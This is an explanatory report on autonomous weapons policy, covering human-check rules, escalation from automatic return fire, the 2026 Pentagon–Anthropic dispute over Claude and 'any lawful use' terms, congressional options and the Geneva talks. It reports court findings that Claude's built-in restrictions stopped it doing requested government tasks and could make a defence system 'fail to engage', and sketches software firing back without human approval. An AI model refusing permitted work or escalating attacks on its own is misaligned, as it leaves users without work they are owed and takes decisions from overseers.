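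Military officers can fairly object that any fixed minimum time for checking would be arbitrary. Thirty seconds would be far too long when defending against a ballistic missile and far too short when considering a strike beside a hospital. Rules could instead depend on the kind of mission. For a building that has stood in the same place for years, a headquarters could require someone to open a recent image and check the date of the record before approving a strike. The delay would matter little because the building can't move. The same requirement would effectively prevent soldiers from firing at a drone ten seconds from a fuel depot.

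### Could the tools spare civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot could be more restrained than a soldier because it doesn't have to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until a target was confirmed. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have corrected its mistake.

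The argument that a machine can wait for certainty because it is expendable works for an unoccupied robot but not for most air defence. If a gun protecting a barracks waits for certainty, it puts the people inside at risk, whether a person or a machine decides when to fire. Accepting the loss of a machine also doesn't prevent errors when the machine rates a wrong identification as certain.

Decision-support tools could spare civilians by showing a commander that there is a clinic next to a launcher, which doesn't require a machine to choose the target. The benefit also depends on how the Army uses the time saved. Suppose software cuts the work on each target from 20 minutes to 5. A staff could spend 5 of the saved minutes on a second check and still handle twice as many targets. If it spent all the saved time on more strikes, it could handle four times as many targets, but with no extra checking.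 The number of mistakes could then rise even if the rate per strike fell.

### Would restraint help China and Russia?

Anderson argues that an army without AI will be at a disadvantage against one that has it. The evidence from Geneva supports him more on Russia than on China. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, says Russia led the opposition at the November 2026 weapons talks, while China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China risked little by taking this position, because a single objection could block a treaty.

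Verification is also hard. A drone that needs an operator's click before it attacks may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second. A country that kept its promise would struggle to confirm that its rival had done so.

Supporters of a treaty can point to the convention banning landmines. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified it, but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. A treaty can therefore influence even a country that stays out. But ThePrint reports that European countries have recently withdrawn from the ban because of Russian threats, which suggests that such limits are weakest when a country feels endangered.

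Armies can also lose an advantage by automating too early. After the friendly-fire losses of 2003, the Air Force's restrictions effectively took Patriot out of combat. If a fleet of autonomous weapons made similar mistakes, commanders might have to ground them all during a war. General warnings about adversaries don't show that an autonomous weapon would win more battles than one under closer control, so the Army would have to test both to find out.

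### Automatic return fire

Some critics worry that automated exchanges could escalate before leaders can intervene. The Korea Times reports that security experts in the United States and China have called for safeguards on military AI, including its use in nuclear weapons.

Suppose two armies have software that fires back automatically at the source of an attack. A false track makes one side fire a single rocket. Each side then answers with twice as many rockets as it received, and each reply takes two minutes. Ten minutes later, the fifth reply would be 32 rockets, and an officer might still be trying to reach a minister by telephone. If the first side required a person to approve any second salvo, its software would stop after one rocket, and the exchange would end after three rockets in total unless somebody on that side chose to continue. In this example, one army can limit the danger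 without a treaty or a cooperative enemy.

The doubling is invented, and the Army has not announced a plan for automatic return fire. But Williams's description of IBCS, the Army's air-defence network, does not rule out an automatic strike on a missile's launch point. Automated interception is less worrying because if software shoots down 20 drones before they kill anyone, leaders face less pressure to retaliate and have more time to find out who sent the drones.

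### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a contract dispute over these questions. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

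Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, describes how the talks collapsed. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

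"Any lawful use" matters because neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons outright. A company that accepts the phrase lets the Pentagon decide whether to use its model in such weapons. Hegseth has kept that option open by refusing to accept Anthropic's limit and by answering indirectly when senators asked in April whether people would always make the lethal decisions.

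Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Better models could remove the practical objection to autonomous weapons, but not the moral objection to surveillance.

The Pentagon's main worry was that Claude might refuse to work at a critical moment. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, according to the court, restrictions built into the model had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". Emil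 Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

How serious a refusal would be depends on what Claude is used for. In May CBS News reported that operators used it to query Maven Smart System. If Claude refused to answer there, an analyst would have to search the detections another way, but a battery with an approved target could still fire. If Claude controlled the launch of interceptors, a refusal could let a missile through. The Pentagon therefore has a strong reason not to give that control to a model that might refuse. The same reason applies to a model that might misidentify the target, which is close to Anthropic's own point about reliability.

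The courts have split, partly because Hegseth issued two designations under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case concerns risks from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate a system. The Washington majority held that the law applies even if the supplier has no hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish a US company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

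In both rulings, the judges decided how far the government may go in excluding a supplier that refuses its terms, not whether AI is ready for autonomous weapons.

Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

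In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove it only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The May report predates the Pentagon's 30 September deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related work, so it doesn't show whether Maven still uses Claude. If another company's model has replaced Claude under "any lawful use" terms, that model may fail in the same ways, without the contractual limits on its use.

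### What Congress can decide

Congress could write into law the limits that Anthropic tried to write into a contract. A statute would address Michael's complaint about private companies, because elected politicians would set the rule. It would also bind every supplier, whereas the Pentagon can avoid one company's terms by buying from another.

So far Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, but neither act requires a person to authorise each attack.

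The bill for fiscal 2027, in which senators proposed an autonomous warfare command, could speed up the spread of such weapons. It has cleared committee. The bill is still pending, The Vanguard USA reports, and the House would also have to approve the command. Hegseth also needs Congress to approve the $50 billion, so lawmakers could attach conditions. They could, for instance, release money for a weapon only after independent testers had reported how often it picked the wrong target.

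A separate Senate bill would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report incidents. These reports could give Congress some of the missing data on targeting errors if "incidents" included misidentified targets and not just security breaches.

### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on its final report, according to a United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross considered an earlier draft of that report a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding agreement.

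The parties began their five-yearly review conference on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules. The United States instead proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU. The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The parties will spend two years trying to "elaborate" an agreement by consensus, but left open whether it would be binding.

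Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar count from the middle of the conference. Edwards cites a figure of 130 from Stop Killer Robots, which must include countries outside the convention because the convention has only 128 parties. WGCU lists France and Germany among the countries calling for binding rules, but Antena 3 lists both among the opponents.

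Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in different ways. Cyprus Mail reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise. The US delegation said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

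Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", while the conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, considered it a significant achievement. The two-year deadline is a gain over the five years that Washington wanted, but it doesn't guarantee a treaty, because any one of the 128 parties can still block the final text.

Countries that want stronger rules could negotiate outside the convention, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions. The treaty wouldn't bind the United States, Russia or Israel if they declined to join, but it could still affect the US Army through its allies. If the treaty barred an ally from helping with certain autonomous attacks, the ally's radars might have to stop sending tracks to an American battery whenever the battery switched to a prohibited automatic mode.
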